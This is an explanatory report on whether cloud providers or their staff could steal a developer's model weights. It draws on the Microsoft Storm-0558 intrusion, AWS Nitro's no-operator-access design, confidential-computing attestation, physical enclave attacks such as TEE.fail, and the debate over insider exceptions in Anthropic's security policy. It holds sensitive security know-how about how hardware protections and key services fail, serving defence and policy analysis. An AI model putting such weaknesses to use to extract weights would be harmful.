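The best-documented recent failure at a large provider happened at Microsoft in 2023. Hackers known as Storm-0558 obtained a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's systems used to confirm a customer's identity. They used it to read more than 500 mailboxes at 22 organisations, according to SC Media, which links the group to China's Ministry of State Security. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns.

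The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel set up to study major incidents, investigated for seven months. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) reports the board's finding that the key dated from 2016 and, combined with a flaw in Microsoft's checks, gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account". Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had stolen the key. The board concluded that the intrusion should never have happened and, according to TechTarget, that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul".

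The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) also found that Microsoft learned of the intrusion from a customer that had noticed something odd, and that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. The second finding is official evidence that large hosts can differ in how well they protect their customers, so an average risk for "the cloud" would be misleading.

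The stolen key gave access to email, and nothing in these findings indicates that it could have given access to stored weights. But that one key exposed many customers who had made no mistakes themselves. Even a developer that chooses all its settings correctly still depends on its provider's identity system.

Microsoft has had other security failures. RAND notes that Lapsus$, a loosely organised group that included teenagers, got into Microsoft and Nvidia in 2022, so states aren't the only threat to such companies. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of its own confidential data, including passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. That is many times the size of a frontier model's weights. In September 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's identity service that could have made him an administrator of almost any customer's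 account. Microsoft had already fixed it and said it had found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with stealing confidential files while secretly working with companies in China. The files described the chips and software that Google's AI data centres use to train and run models. Ding had copied files for about a year, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The files did not include a model's weights, but the case shows that an employee of a major cloud company could take valuable AI secrets for months before the company stopped him.

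In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain computer systems for the US Department of Defense. American staff with security clearances supervised the work, but many lacked the technical skill to judge what the engineers were doing. This created a risk of infiltration by a state, though ProPublica did not show that anyone had used the arrangement to steal data. Microsoft said within days that it would stop using engineers in China for this work. The case shows developers that the people who maintain a host's systems can be in a different country from its data centre.

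In the two leaks of model weights that RAND cites, the weights got out through outsiders the developer had chosen to share them with, not through break-ins at cloud providers. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had put a copy online. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French developer Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. A large cloud company guards its copies far more closely than a research group with a download link, so these cases are little evidence of how often a host would lose them.

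The public record is also incomplete. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Someone who steals weights to use them secretly has good reason not to publish them, and the victim may never find out. The known incidents are therefore good evidence that certain failures can happen, but a poor basis for estimating p in the formula.

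### Would a cloud company steal a customer's model?

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, started an online argument about whether Amazon, Google or Microsoft might take Claude's weights. His main complaint concerned the wording of Anthropic's security policy, but the discussion soon turned to whether the danger was real. He guessed there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a corporate espionage team capable of the theft, and about a 6% chance that one of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

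Habryka called the scenario unlikely and offered no evidence that any of the companies had tried it. The 6% is the chance of an attempt, which could fail. If half of such attempts succeeded, the risk of theft would be 3% a year, about the same as the illustrative total for three ordinary hosts. Even a small chance of deliberate theft by a host could therefore add as much risk as all the outside attackers.

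His argument rested on the amount of money at stake. He asked people to imagine that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, that stealing Claude would make this 10% more likely, and that the chance of getting caught was below 10%. Taking both of the last two figures as exactly 10 percentage points gives:

expected gain = 30% × 10% = 3% of the company's value

expected loss = 10% × the share of its value lost if caught

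On these figures, theft pays if getting caught would cost Microsoft less than 30% of its value. With a 50% chance of getting caught, theft would pay only if the loss were under 6%. The conclusion depends heavily on the chance of getting caught and the size of the loss, and nobody knows either number.

Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, thought the calculation focused on the wrong thing. He argued that theft of this kind would almost certainly be a serious crime and could send executives to prison and permanently damage the company. He put the chance that Microsoft had a team for spying on its own American customers at roughly zero. Executives who ordered a theft would risk their own freedom for a gain that went mostly to shareholders, so it could be a terrible bet for them even if it looked good for the company.

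Habryka answered that executives do sometimes commit crimes under pressure. He cited Volkswagen, which cheated on diesel emissions tests and, in his view, had much less to gain. The case shows that a large company can keep a fraud going for years, but it is weaker evidence about theft from a customer, because Volkswagen wasn't risking a contract with the party it deceived.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. He thought their executives were unlikely to approve such a plan, at least until AI became far more capable. As an Anthropic employee, he had an interest in defending its choice of hosts, but he also had a better view of those relationships than an outsider. He partly agreed with Habryka, since both expected the temptation to steal to grow as models became more valuable.

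Another participant pointed out that the same companies run computing for classified US government work and so know how to control insiders. Habryka replied that Claude mostly ran in ordinary data centres, where executives could arrange physical access to the machines. How far the hardware could stop them is a separate technical question. Habryka's claim about Microsoft was premature, since Azure didn't host Claude until seven months later.

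The contracts disclosed since then strengthen the case for deterrence. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon and Google exceed $230 billion, and stealing the weights would surely count as a material breach, which would let Anthropic cancel the Amazon contract. Either company would also damage its own investment in Anthropic. SpaceX, which wasn't part of Habryka's estimate, would risk losing rent due to reach roughly $37 billion a year.

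The gain from theft may also be smaller than Habryka assumed. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology had not given it a leading model of its own by late 2025, although the contract had limited how it could use OpenAI's research. A stolen model would be harder to exploit than a licensed one, because the company that stole it couldn't sell it openly and the engineers who used it would have to keep the secret, even after they changed jobs.

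These deterrents work best against a decision by the whole company. They might be weaker against a manager whose career depends on a struggling model, because the manager would get the credit for an improvement while the company would bear most of the loss if the contract collapsed. The manager would also have an easier task than Habryka's espionage team, since copying a few design details would be much harder to notice than moving terabytes of weights and wouldn't need an executive's permission.

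## Can technical protections keep the weights from the host itself?

A cloud provider can restrain individual employees by building machines that its own staff can't log in to, as AWS says it has done. A developer can also use confidential computing, which should in principle protect the weights even from a hostile host. The hardware keeps the weights encrypted in memory, and the developer withholds the decryption key until it has checked which software is running. But in 2025 academic researchers broke leading versions of confidential computing with equipment costing under $1,000.

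### How AWS keeps its own staff out

AWS's modern virtual machines run on a platform called Nitro, which has three main parts, according to AWS (2024). Nitro Cards are separate circuit boards that control the server and handle its storage and network traffic. A security chip checks the server's basic software at startup. The hypervisor, a program AWS has cut down to a minimum, divides one server into several virtual machines.

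On an ordinary server, an administrator with full privileges can read whatever is in memory. Nitro has no administrator account of this kind, according to the AWS engineer Anthony Liguori in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*. Maintenance staff can use only a short list of commands, all of which AWS logs and none of which can read a customer's data. AWS has also written these limits into its service terms (Wilson, 2026, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*), so breaking them would be a breach of contract.

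Nitro protects whoever rents the virtual machine. If Anthropic rents AWS machines to train Claude, Nitro should keep AWS's operators out. On Bedrock, AWS's own accounts run the model, so the renter is another part of AWS. Nitro alone wouldn't stop the Bedrock team from logging in to its own machines.

In December 2025 AWS described how Mantle, the inference engine behind Bedrock, addresses this problem. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* explains that its engineers left out every tool for opening a remote session. Automated systems administer the machines, and Mantle accepts new inference software only after checking its signature. According to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, the design covers every model on Bedrock, including those that customers reach through the older address.

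AWS words its promise in terms of customers' data. In its summary of the post, AWS says the design "eliminates any technical means for AWS operators to access customer data", and it gives prompts and completions (the model's answers) as examples. The post mentions weights once, to say that the services handling them produce signed records of the software those services are running. It doesn't say whether Anthropic or OpenAI can check those records.

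Staff who can't log in to a machine to read prompts can't log in to read the weights either, because both are in the same memory. But the weights also pass through places that prompts never reach and that the promise about prompts doesn't cover, such as the storage where AWS keeps its copy of a developer's software. In his 2026 slides, Wilson comes closer to covering weights, writing that inference must not expose "inputs or model weights to operators", but he lists this as a challenge that AI poses without stating it as a commitment to developers.

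### What the outside reviewers checked

In late 2022, AWS hired NCC Group, a British security company, to review seven claims about Nitro, including that no employee can log in to the underlying server and that servers run only tested and signed software. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of the report, found no gap in the design that would undermine any of the seven claims.

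The reviewers also described how AWS limits the harm a dishonest operator could do. Each operator receives a digital pass that works only for certain machines and expires quickly, and quotas restrict how much the operator can affect in a given period. The reviewers judged that misuse would do about as much damage as a small hardware failure. That comparison fits an operator who shuts machines down, but it would be less reassuring about theft, since a thief needs only one copy of the weights. However, the reviewers found no command that would let an operator copy them.

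The review was narrower than AWS's headline about "confidential compute capabilities" suggests. Redford and Kuan interviewed AWS engineers and read documents AWS supplied. They did no practical testing and couldn't confirm that AWS had built the system as designed. They left out physical security, the hypervisor, the firmware (the basic software built into hardware) and the Nitro Cards. They also gave no assurance about later changes, whether voluntary or compelled. The review came more than two years before AWS described Mantle.

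AWS has since produced stronger evidence about one of the missing parts. In 2026 it introduced the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps virtual machines on the same server apart. Wilson says AWS backed it with 330,000 lines of computer-checked mathematical proof. A proof covers every situation that fits its assumptions, whereas testing can cover only some of the situations a program will face. This should make it much harder for one AWS customer to read another's memory, though the proof can't show that a particular server is running the proven program.

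### Stopping an employee and stopping the company

AWS decides which software to sign. If one engineer wrote a version of Mantle that copied the weights to another disk, the machines would reject it because it lacked a valid signature. But they would accept it if AWS's management ordered the change and the people who approve and sign software agreed.

Customers might not notice such a change. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* says that AWS engineers can update the software on the Nitro Cards while customers' programs keep running, with almost no visible effect. This helps AWS fix security flaws quickly, but it also means that outsiders can't infer from uninterrupted service that nothing has changed.

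NCC Group found that AWS's software passes through multiple checks before it reaches a server, so a secret order would still need several people to cooperate. Each of them might refuse or report the plan. These checks could be enough to stop the manager whose model is performing poorly and who wants to see how Claude works. They offer less protection against an order from the company's leadership, or a government demand that the company decides to obey.

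AWS has loosened zero operator access once, when it introduced human review of flagged prompts for some Claude models. It did so openly and for safety reasons, but the change shows that the protection depends on software and rules that AWS can revise.

### How confidential computing works

With confidential computing, the developer doesn't have to rely on the host's choice of software. The processor sets aside an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the machine's operating system can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a design in which the developer releases its weights only to an enclave it has checked:

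1. The developer encrypts the weights and places them in the host's storage. It keeps the decryption key in a separate key service.
2. The host starts a loading program inside an enclave. The program contains no secrets, so the host can read its code.
3. The hardware measures the program by calculating a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code.
4. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation, a statement that contains the fingerprint and the public key.
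5. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the version that the developer approved. If both are correct, it encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it over.
6. The enclave uses its private key to unlock the weights' key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips.

Suppose the host adds one line to the loading program to save the decrypted weights to a disk. The program's fingerprint changes, so the key service does not send the key, and the host has only an encrypted file.

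The protection may not slow the model down much. Hazy Research measured a delay of less than 1% in a research prototype running a 32-billion-parameter model on inputs of about 8,000 tokens. But that model is small by frontier standards. The largest models run on many chips that constantly exchange data, and encrypting those exchanges could slow them down more.

Anthropic lists the security of model weights as one of its two main reasons for working on the technique. The blog post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services of this kind by mid-2027.

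### Where the design can fail

The key service is the weakest point if the host runs it. Developers have a reason to use the host's service because it often has built-in support for checking attestations. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the host, which also holds the encrypted file, could bypass the service's rules and decrypt the weights.

A developer can instead run the key service on its own machines. It then has to protect the keys, secure the connection to the host and verify attestations correctly, all of which are hard to engineer. The strictest option is to create the key inside the enclave and never let it leave, which RAND's two highest security levels effectively require. Some cloud enclaves have no permanent storage, so a key kept this way would be lost whenever the enclave shut down.

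The developer also needs to know which source code produced the program with the approved fingerprint. If the host compiles the loading program, it could publish harmless source code and build something different. The two companies can solve this with a reproducible build, in which each compiles the same source code separately and gets an identical program. If the fingerprints of the two programs match, neither company added anything when compiling.

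An outdated approval can also expose the weights. Suppose a developer approves version 1 of the program, then finds a flaw and moves to version 2. If the developer forgets to withdraw approval of version 1, the host can run the old program, receive the key and use the flaw to extract the weights.

The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic doesn't cover training or the connections between AI chips that share a model. They note that an insecure backup would defeat the whole scheme, since a thief could take the weights from it without touching the enclave. They wrote the paper as a design guide, so it doesn't report whether any of Anthropic's hosts met these standards in June 2025.

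### Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips

An enclave on the ordinary processor can't protect the weights once they move to the AI chips. Nvidia has built protection into its AI chips since the H100, which shipped in 2023. When this protection is on, an H100 receives encrypted data, decrypts it internally and switches off features that engineers normally use to inspect its memory.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also protect a model that is too big for one chip. The system encrypts data moving between the processor and the GPUs, and between one GPU and another, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). A developer checks one attestation for the Intel processor and another for the GPUs. This fills part of the gap in the 2025 paper, but a model that runs across several machines also needs protection on the network between them.

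Google announced confidential machines with Nvidia H100s in May 2025, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk. Anthropic also runs Claude on Google's own TPU chips, and it is unclear whether Google lets an outside developer check a TPU in the same way. This matters because Anthropic has committed to using TPUs on a large scale.

Amazon relies on Nitro to protect Trainium. In a statement quoted by AWSInsider (2024), the company said its employees had no mechanism to reach data customers sent to an AI chip, naming Trainium and several kinds of Nvidia machine. Wilson made a similar claim about AI chips in 2026. Neither statement mentions Trainium encrypting the weights in its own memory or signing its own attestation. AWS's approach may be closer to what Pattern Labs and Anthropic call bridging, in which an ordinary AI chip becomes an extension of a protected virtual machine. They caution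 that bridging isn't fully secure, because the data travels to the chip unencrypted.

AWS uses "confidential computing" to mean that its operators have no way into a customer's virtual machine, and it calls this protection "always on". Nvidia uses "confidential computing" to mean encryption and attestation in the chip. A developer comparing the two would need to ask who could read the weights if the host's own software were hostile.

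| AI chip | Designer | Protection described in public | Whom the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and Blackwell | Nvidia | Encryption and attestation in the chip | Nvidia, and the processor's maker |
| Google TPU | Google | Unclear for outside developers | Google |
| Amazon Trainium | Amazon | No operator access, through Nitro | Amazon |

### When the host also makes the chip

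An attestation is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it. The hardware that protects this key is called the root of trust. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) explains that Intel signs attestations for its processors with a key it manages, while each AMD processor has its own keys, which a customer can trace back to AMD. A cloud company using these processors can't forge an attestation unless it extracts a key or gets help from the manufacturer.

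According to AWS's documentation, the root of trust at AWS is the Nitro Controller, which Amazon makes itself. Amazon's chip company, Annapurna Labs, produces both the Nitro hardware and Trainium. A developer that checks an attestation from Nitro is relying on Amazon to report honestly on its own machine. The check can still reveal that an intruder or a dishonest employee has changed the software, but it can't protect the developer from Amazon if Amazon controls both the software and the key. The same would be true of Google if it signed attestations for its own TPUs.

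Publishing the design of a root of trust would help somewhat, because anyone could then inspect it for flaws or backdoors. Microsoft hired NCC Group in 2023 to assess one published design, Caliptra, and NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) describes the assessment. But inspecting the design doesn't prove that a factory built a particular chip to match it, so the developer still has to trust the manufacturer or find an independent way to examine the chips.

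Buying chips from a separate company doesn't guarantee protection either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which AMD's Milan server processors derive their attestation keys. A host that did this could present false attestations without AMD's help. The attack applies to an older generation of processors, so a developer could reduce the danger by refusing to release its key to those processors.

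### Physical attacks on protected hardware

In 2025 several research teams showed that someone with access to a server could defeat confidential computing by attaching a device to the server's memory. The most serious result was TEE.fail ("TEE" stands for trusted execution environment, another term for an enclave). TEE.fail extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, in some cases from fully updated machines that passed their manufacturers' checks, according to The Hacker News (2025).

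| Research | What it broke | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM, 2025 | Enclaves on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory | A device attached to the memory |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Newer Intel and AMD protections, and through them Nvidia's | A device costing under $1,000 and control of the operating system |
| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026 | The root secret of AMD's Milan processors | Software only |

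The move from DDR4 to DDR5 memory mattered because the newest confidential machines use DDR5. SecurityWeek reports that the TEE.fail researchers published the plans for their device. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an account in which the attack takes three minutes.

The Nvidia result relied on stolen processor keys and didn't involve reading a GPU's memory. Nvidia's protection depends on the processor's attestation, so the researchers could use the keys to run AI programs without protection while the machine still passed its checks. This defeats the fifth step of the design above, because the developer's key service would receive a valid signature and the right fingerprint, and would send the key to a machine that the host could read.

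TEE.fail and Battering RAM both exploit the way the processors encrypt memory. The same data in the same place always produces the same scrambled result, so an observer can learn from the repetitions. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), manufacturers can fix this only by changing the part of the processor that encrypts memory. Servers already in data centres will therefore keep the weakness until they are replaced.

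The manufacturers explicitly exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to withstand, but buyers might not realise this, according to the security researcher HD Moore, quoted in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). The same article criticises all three chipmakers for promoting the technology for servers in remote places, where physical tampering is a leading danger. AMD has added defences against some memory attacks, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, but TEE.fail got past one of them, Ciphertext Hiding.

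TEE.fail suggests that the Intel and AMD products the researchers attacked don't meet the requirement for tamper-resistant hardware at RAND's two highest security levels.

For most attackers, getting to the machine is the hard part. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes guards, cameras, biometric checks and at least two rounds of two-factor authentication before staff reach the servers. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in guarded data centres are more resistant to these attacks. But the host controls the guards and cameras, so if its management wants to tamper with a server, it can send someone who is allowed in. The host also already controls the software that TEE.fail requires.

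The developer can't easily tell that this has happened. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, said in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that a user can't verify whether a server is in a reputable building or "an attacker's basement". Unlike most users, a developer with a large contract can visit the data centre, but an attestation won't show what happens to the hardware after the visit.

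Most of this research targeted keys, but some attacks have targeted models directly. Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights by observing encrypted memory.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

If a thief can read the weights, the developer can still try to make them slow to remove. The time depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

time = size in bits ÷ bits per second

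One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. With the lower limit, a security team has three months to notice the transfer instead of less than a day.

A strict limit is practical because a language model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A token of English text is roughly four characters, which take up four bytes. If a group of chips produces 10,000 tokens a second for all its users together, it sends:

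10,000 × 4 bytes × 8 bits = 320,000 bits per second

This is about a third of a megabit, so even the stricter limit would leave room for ordinary text. Images, long logs and other data would need more.

The developer has to limit the total transfer rate as well as the rate of each connection. If 100 groups of chips are each limited to 1 megabit per second, a thief who controls all of them can send a different part of the model from each one. At the combined 100 megabits per second, the theft takes 22 hours again. Compressing the weights to half their size would also shorten the theft, from 93 days to about 46 over a single 1-megabit-per-second connection.

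The limit on transfer speed can apply only where traffic leaves the data centre. Connections inside the data centre have to be fast, because nobody could run a service if each new copy of the weights took three months to reach another group of chips.

On hosted machines, the cloud company usually owns the equipment at that point. Its network staff could raise the limit, exempt one destination or add a route that the developer's monitoring doesn't cover. Someone could also carry the weights out of the building on a portable drive. On Bedrock, AWS runs both the model and the network, so any limit there depends on AWS enforcing it against itself.

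A developer could make the limit harder to bypass by building it into the enclave program. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the enclave can communicate only through one fixed channel, and the host can't change the program without changing its fingerprint. The host could still copy the encrypted file at full speed, and might keep the copy for years in the hope of stealing the key or breaking the encryption.

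### The argument about physical access

Habryka's post about Anthropic's hosts also led to a short technical dispute. He claimed that a team with nearly unlimited physical access to the machines running Claude could extract the weights without much difficulty.

A commenter replied that well-built clouds don't allow this even when somebody can enter the server rooms. The commenter gave AWS as an example, citing zero operator access, tamper-resistant chips and NCC Group's review. The commenter thought Habryka had confused being near a machine with being able to read its contents.

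The commenter was right about an executive who just walks up to a server, because Nitro has no login prompt and an encrypted drive can't be read without its key. But NCC Group's review excluded physical attackers, so it doesn't support the larger claim that Nitro would withstand a team with tools and time.

Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating its protections. He thought a "mildly sophisticated" team could get unencrypted weights from a typical rack running Claude. He also took the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic as a sign that data centres didn't yet meet the paper's standards. This inference is weak because companies also publish design guides for systems they have started to build. TEE.fail, published a few weeks before his post, is better evidence for his view.

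Even so, TEE.fail doesn't prove his claim about a typical rack. It attacked Intel and AMD enclaves, not AWS's Nitro or Google's TPUs, and it didn't extract a frontier model's weights from a working cluster of AI chips. A machine without memory encryption might be easier to attack than the ones it tested. In an older post, AWS described memory encryption as an extra defence against physical attacks and said it was on by default for some machines, which implies that others lacked it at the time.

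Karnofsky, from Anthropic, guessed that stealing the weights would be quite difficult for people who could log in to the same machines but had no permission to use the weights, though he wasn't personally confident of this. He was talking more about remote access than about tampering with hardware, so he and Habryka may both have been right.

They also disagreed about how likely a thief was to get caught. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras at its hosts' sites or entry records that the hosts couldn't alter. Without them, Anthropic would have to rely on the host to report when the host's own staff had opened a server. RAND's SL3 calls for independent guards, who would give the developer a witness in the building whom the host doesn't employ.

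## Do developers' security commitments and the law cover cloud partners' staff?

In 2025 Anthropic promised to protect Claude's weights from corporate spies, but it made an exception for some insiders. It never publicly settled whether that exception covered Amazon and Google employees, and it replaced the policy in February 2026. Laws in the European Union and California now require leading developers to address the security of their weights, and a New York law will do so from January 2027. All three laws put the duty on the developer, even when another company runs the machines.

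### Anthropic's promise in 2025

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic describes the early versions as "if-then" commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make dangerous weapons, for example, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 included a standard for preventing misuse and another for preventing the theft of weights. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution before it had determined whether the model required it.

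Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 14 May 2025. Its ASL-3 security standard committed the company to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and listed the attackers Anthropic had in mind.

| Anthropic promised protection against | Anthropic excluded |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups and terrorist organisations | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
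| Corporate espionage teams | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to develop new kinds of attack |
| Internal employees who are "basic" insiders | "Sophisticated" insiders, and insiders working for a state |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | |

A footnote defined a basic insider as someone with no permanent or temporary access to "systems that process model weights", and a sophisticated insider as someone who has such access or can request it.

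Another clause required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. The standard therefore covered cloud companies' data centres, but the clause didn't specify how to classify the people who work in them.

If Anthropic couldn't show that it met the standard, it was supposed to restrict deployment and further training, and as a last resort delete the weights. Its chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether it had shown this. They had to tell the board their decision, but no outside body could overrule them.

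Version 2.2 added the exception for sophisticated insiders. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic argued that a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to give many people access to an unguarded model. It also argued that few employees could steal a model, so excluding them made little difference to the risk.

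The change came about a week before Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3. The timing could mean that Anthropic's security didn't meet the older wording, though Anthropic has published nothing that confirms this. The exception may also weaken the promise about outsiders, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. If an employee with access to the weights could steal them, so could a criminal who had that employee's password and security key.

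### The argument that Anthropic broke its promise

Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that a developer's weights can be no safer than the companies that host them. His case had four premises:

1. Anthropic promised to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams.
2. Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
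3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered it, an espionage team could get to the machines and extract the weights.
4. None of the policy's exceptions applies to such a team.

He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaching its own policy. His complaint was that the company's published commitment didn't match what it was doing. He didn't think this was especially reckless, and he wasn't sure whether good security at Anthropic would be good for the world.

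The promise about espionage teams is clear from the policy. Habryka inferred where the weights were from the regions in which each cloud company offered Claude. That inference works for Amazon and Google, but not for Microsoft, because Anthropic was still running the Foundry version on its own infrastructure. Anthropic had agreed to buy Azure computing, so it may have put weights on Microsoft's machines for its own use, but Claude's availability in Foundry isn't evidence of that.

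The mistake matters most for his postscript, where he guessed that the Microsoft deal had made the breach much worse, though he said he wasn't confident of this. He understood Microsoft's data centres to be less secure than Amazon's or Google's, so ordinary criminals, as well as the host, might be able to reach the weights. Without weights on Azure, the postscript has no basis. The mistake doesn't undermine his main argument, which needs only one host.

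Experts disagree about whether an espionage team could extract the weights, which depends on the host's hardware. Most of the argument with Anthropic was about the exceptions.

Habryka considered the exception for about ten highly capable groups and rejected it for two reasons. He argued that a team entering its own company's building wouldn't need a new kind of attack, and that if Amazon and Google qualified, too many other organisations would also qualify for the total to stay near ten. The policy's wording weakens his first reason, because it excludes groups that are *capable* of developing new attacks, whether or not they need one. Google employs Project Zero, a well-known team that finds previously unknown software flaws, so it could reasonably be on a list of ten. It would be harder to argue that the exception covers all three cloud companies.

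### Two replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models and that "cloud environments are no different". He agreed that making exceptions for particular clouds would have broken the policy, but said Anthropic hadn't made any. He couldn't discuss specific partnerships. He added that "eventually, we will do so for ASL-4+", which could mean either that Anthropic would extend higher protections to the clouds or that it would start treating some clouds differently.

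Habryka asked whether Clinton meant that none of the hosts could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 change addressed the concern, and made other comments off the record.

Anthropic's Karnofsky said more directly that the policy didn't cover the attack Habryka described. Both replies can be true, since Anthropic could apply the same standard on every cloud, as Clinton said, while the standard excluded a cloud company's executives, as Karnofsky said. But a customer who read only Clinton's first reply could easily think Anthropic was promising protection from those executives.

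Karnofsky defended his reading with a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The definition is based on authorised access to an organisation's resources and doesn't require the person to be an employee. He thought it made sense to treat everyone with authorised access as one group, because they are all hard to defend against for similar reasons and a company already has its own reasons to keep the group small and vet its members.

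He also said that, for models at this level, he mainly wanted the policy to prevent attacks by terrorists acting alone or in small groups. He thought that security good enough to stop most opportunistic thieves would deal with that danger, and that Amazon stealing Claude would add little to it. This is a sensible view of the risk of terrorism, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic included corporate espionage teams among the attackers it promised to stop.

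### How many people does the exception cover?

Habryka understood Karnofsky's definition to cover about 2,000 to 3,000 people. He and the people he had consulted had expected the exception to cover 50 to 100. He didn't show how he reached either figure, so they indicate little more than the size of the disagreement.

The number matters because each extra person adds some risk. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each person covered by the exception has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year:

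100 people: 100 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1%

3,000 people: 3,000 ÷ 100,000 = 3%

RAND's third security level limits the number of people who can copy the weights to 20. That limit doesn't count everyone who can access a system that processes the weights, so even the lower estimate of 50 to 100 people doesn't show that Anthropic exceeded it.

Karnofsky replied that he didn't think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. He expected most of the people covered by the exception to work at Anthropic. Habryka thought this missed the point, because a thief acts without permission. He cared about how many people could reach the machines, physically or remotely.

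The footnote was closer to Habryka's version, because it referred to access to systems that process weights and didn't mention authorisation. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He had asked around and still wasn't sure why the policy used the broader phrase.

This clarification left fewer people in the exception, but it revived Habryka's argument. A data centre manager may be able to enter the server room without permission to use the weights. On Karnofsky's narrower definition, that manager isn't a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic's promise would apply. Habryka concluded that Anthropic was in breach if such a person could steal the weights.

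The table shows how the reading of "insider" changes the promise. "Covered" means that Anthropic promised protection from that person.

| Person at a cloud company | Only Anthropic's own staff are insiders | Anyone with access to the machines is an insider | Anyone authorised to access the weights is an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesperson with no access to the machines | Covered | Covered | Covered |
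| Technician who repairs servers but may not use the weights | Covered | Excluded | Apparently covered |
| Engineer authorised to handle the weights | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
| Espionage team sent by an executive | Covered | Excluded | Disputed |

Anthropic's promise covers some of a cloud company's staff on every reading. If AWS's operators really can't log in to the machines that run the models on Bedrock, most of them lack access to systems that process weights. Under the footnote, they are then at most basic insiders, whom Anthropic promised to guard against. Oddly, this means the exception applies to fewer of a host's employees the better the host locks them out.

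### Which reading fits the documents better?

The wording of the policy supports Habryka's position. Anthropic attached the footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees", which most people wouldn't take to include an Amazon technician. Its explanation of the May change also refers to the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft.

Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 protections gives Karnofsky some support. It lists "basic insiders" among the attackers Anthropic must stop, where the policy lists "internal employees". It also requires partners to have security controls equivalent to Anthropic's own, including insider threat protections. An Amazon employee is an insider at Amazon, so Anthropic may have meant "insiders" to include staff wherever the weights were stored.

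The report's list of partner controls also includes multi-factor authentication, code review by more than one person, audit logs, penetration testing and approval before anyone gets access to a model deployment. These would make theft harder for a single dishonest employee, but they offer less protection against the partner's management, because the partner operates the controls.

A participant in the online discussion searched RAND's report on securing weights to see how it used the word "insider". One phrase, "insider threats (e.g., company employees)", seems to allow for insiders who aren't employees, but almost every other passage mentions only employees. Habryka also asked Claude and Gemini, and their answers supported his reading. Those answers add little evidence because both were based on the same ambiguous text, with no information about what Anthropic had intended.

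Under either reading, Anthropic's policy had no rule for attackers who belonged to both an included group and an excluded one. If an Amazon executive gave a spy authorised access to the weights, the spy would be a member of a corporate espionage team, which the policy included, and also a sophisticated insider, which it excluded.

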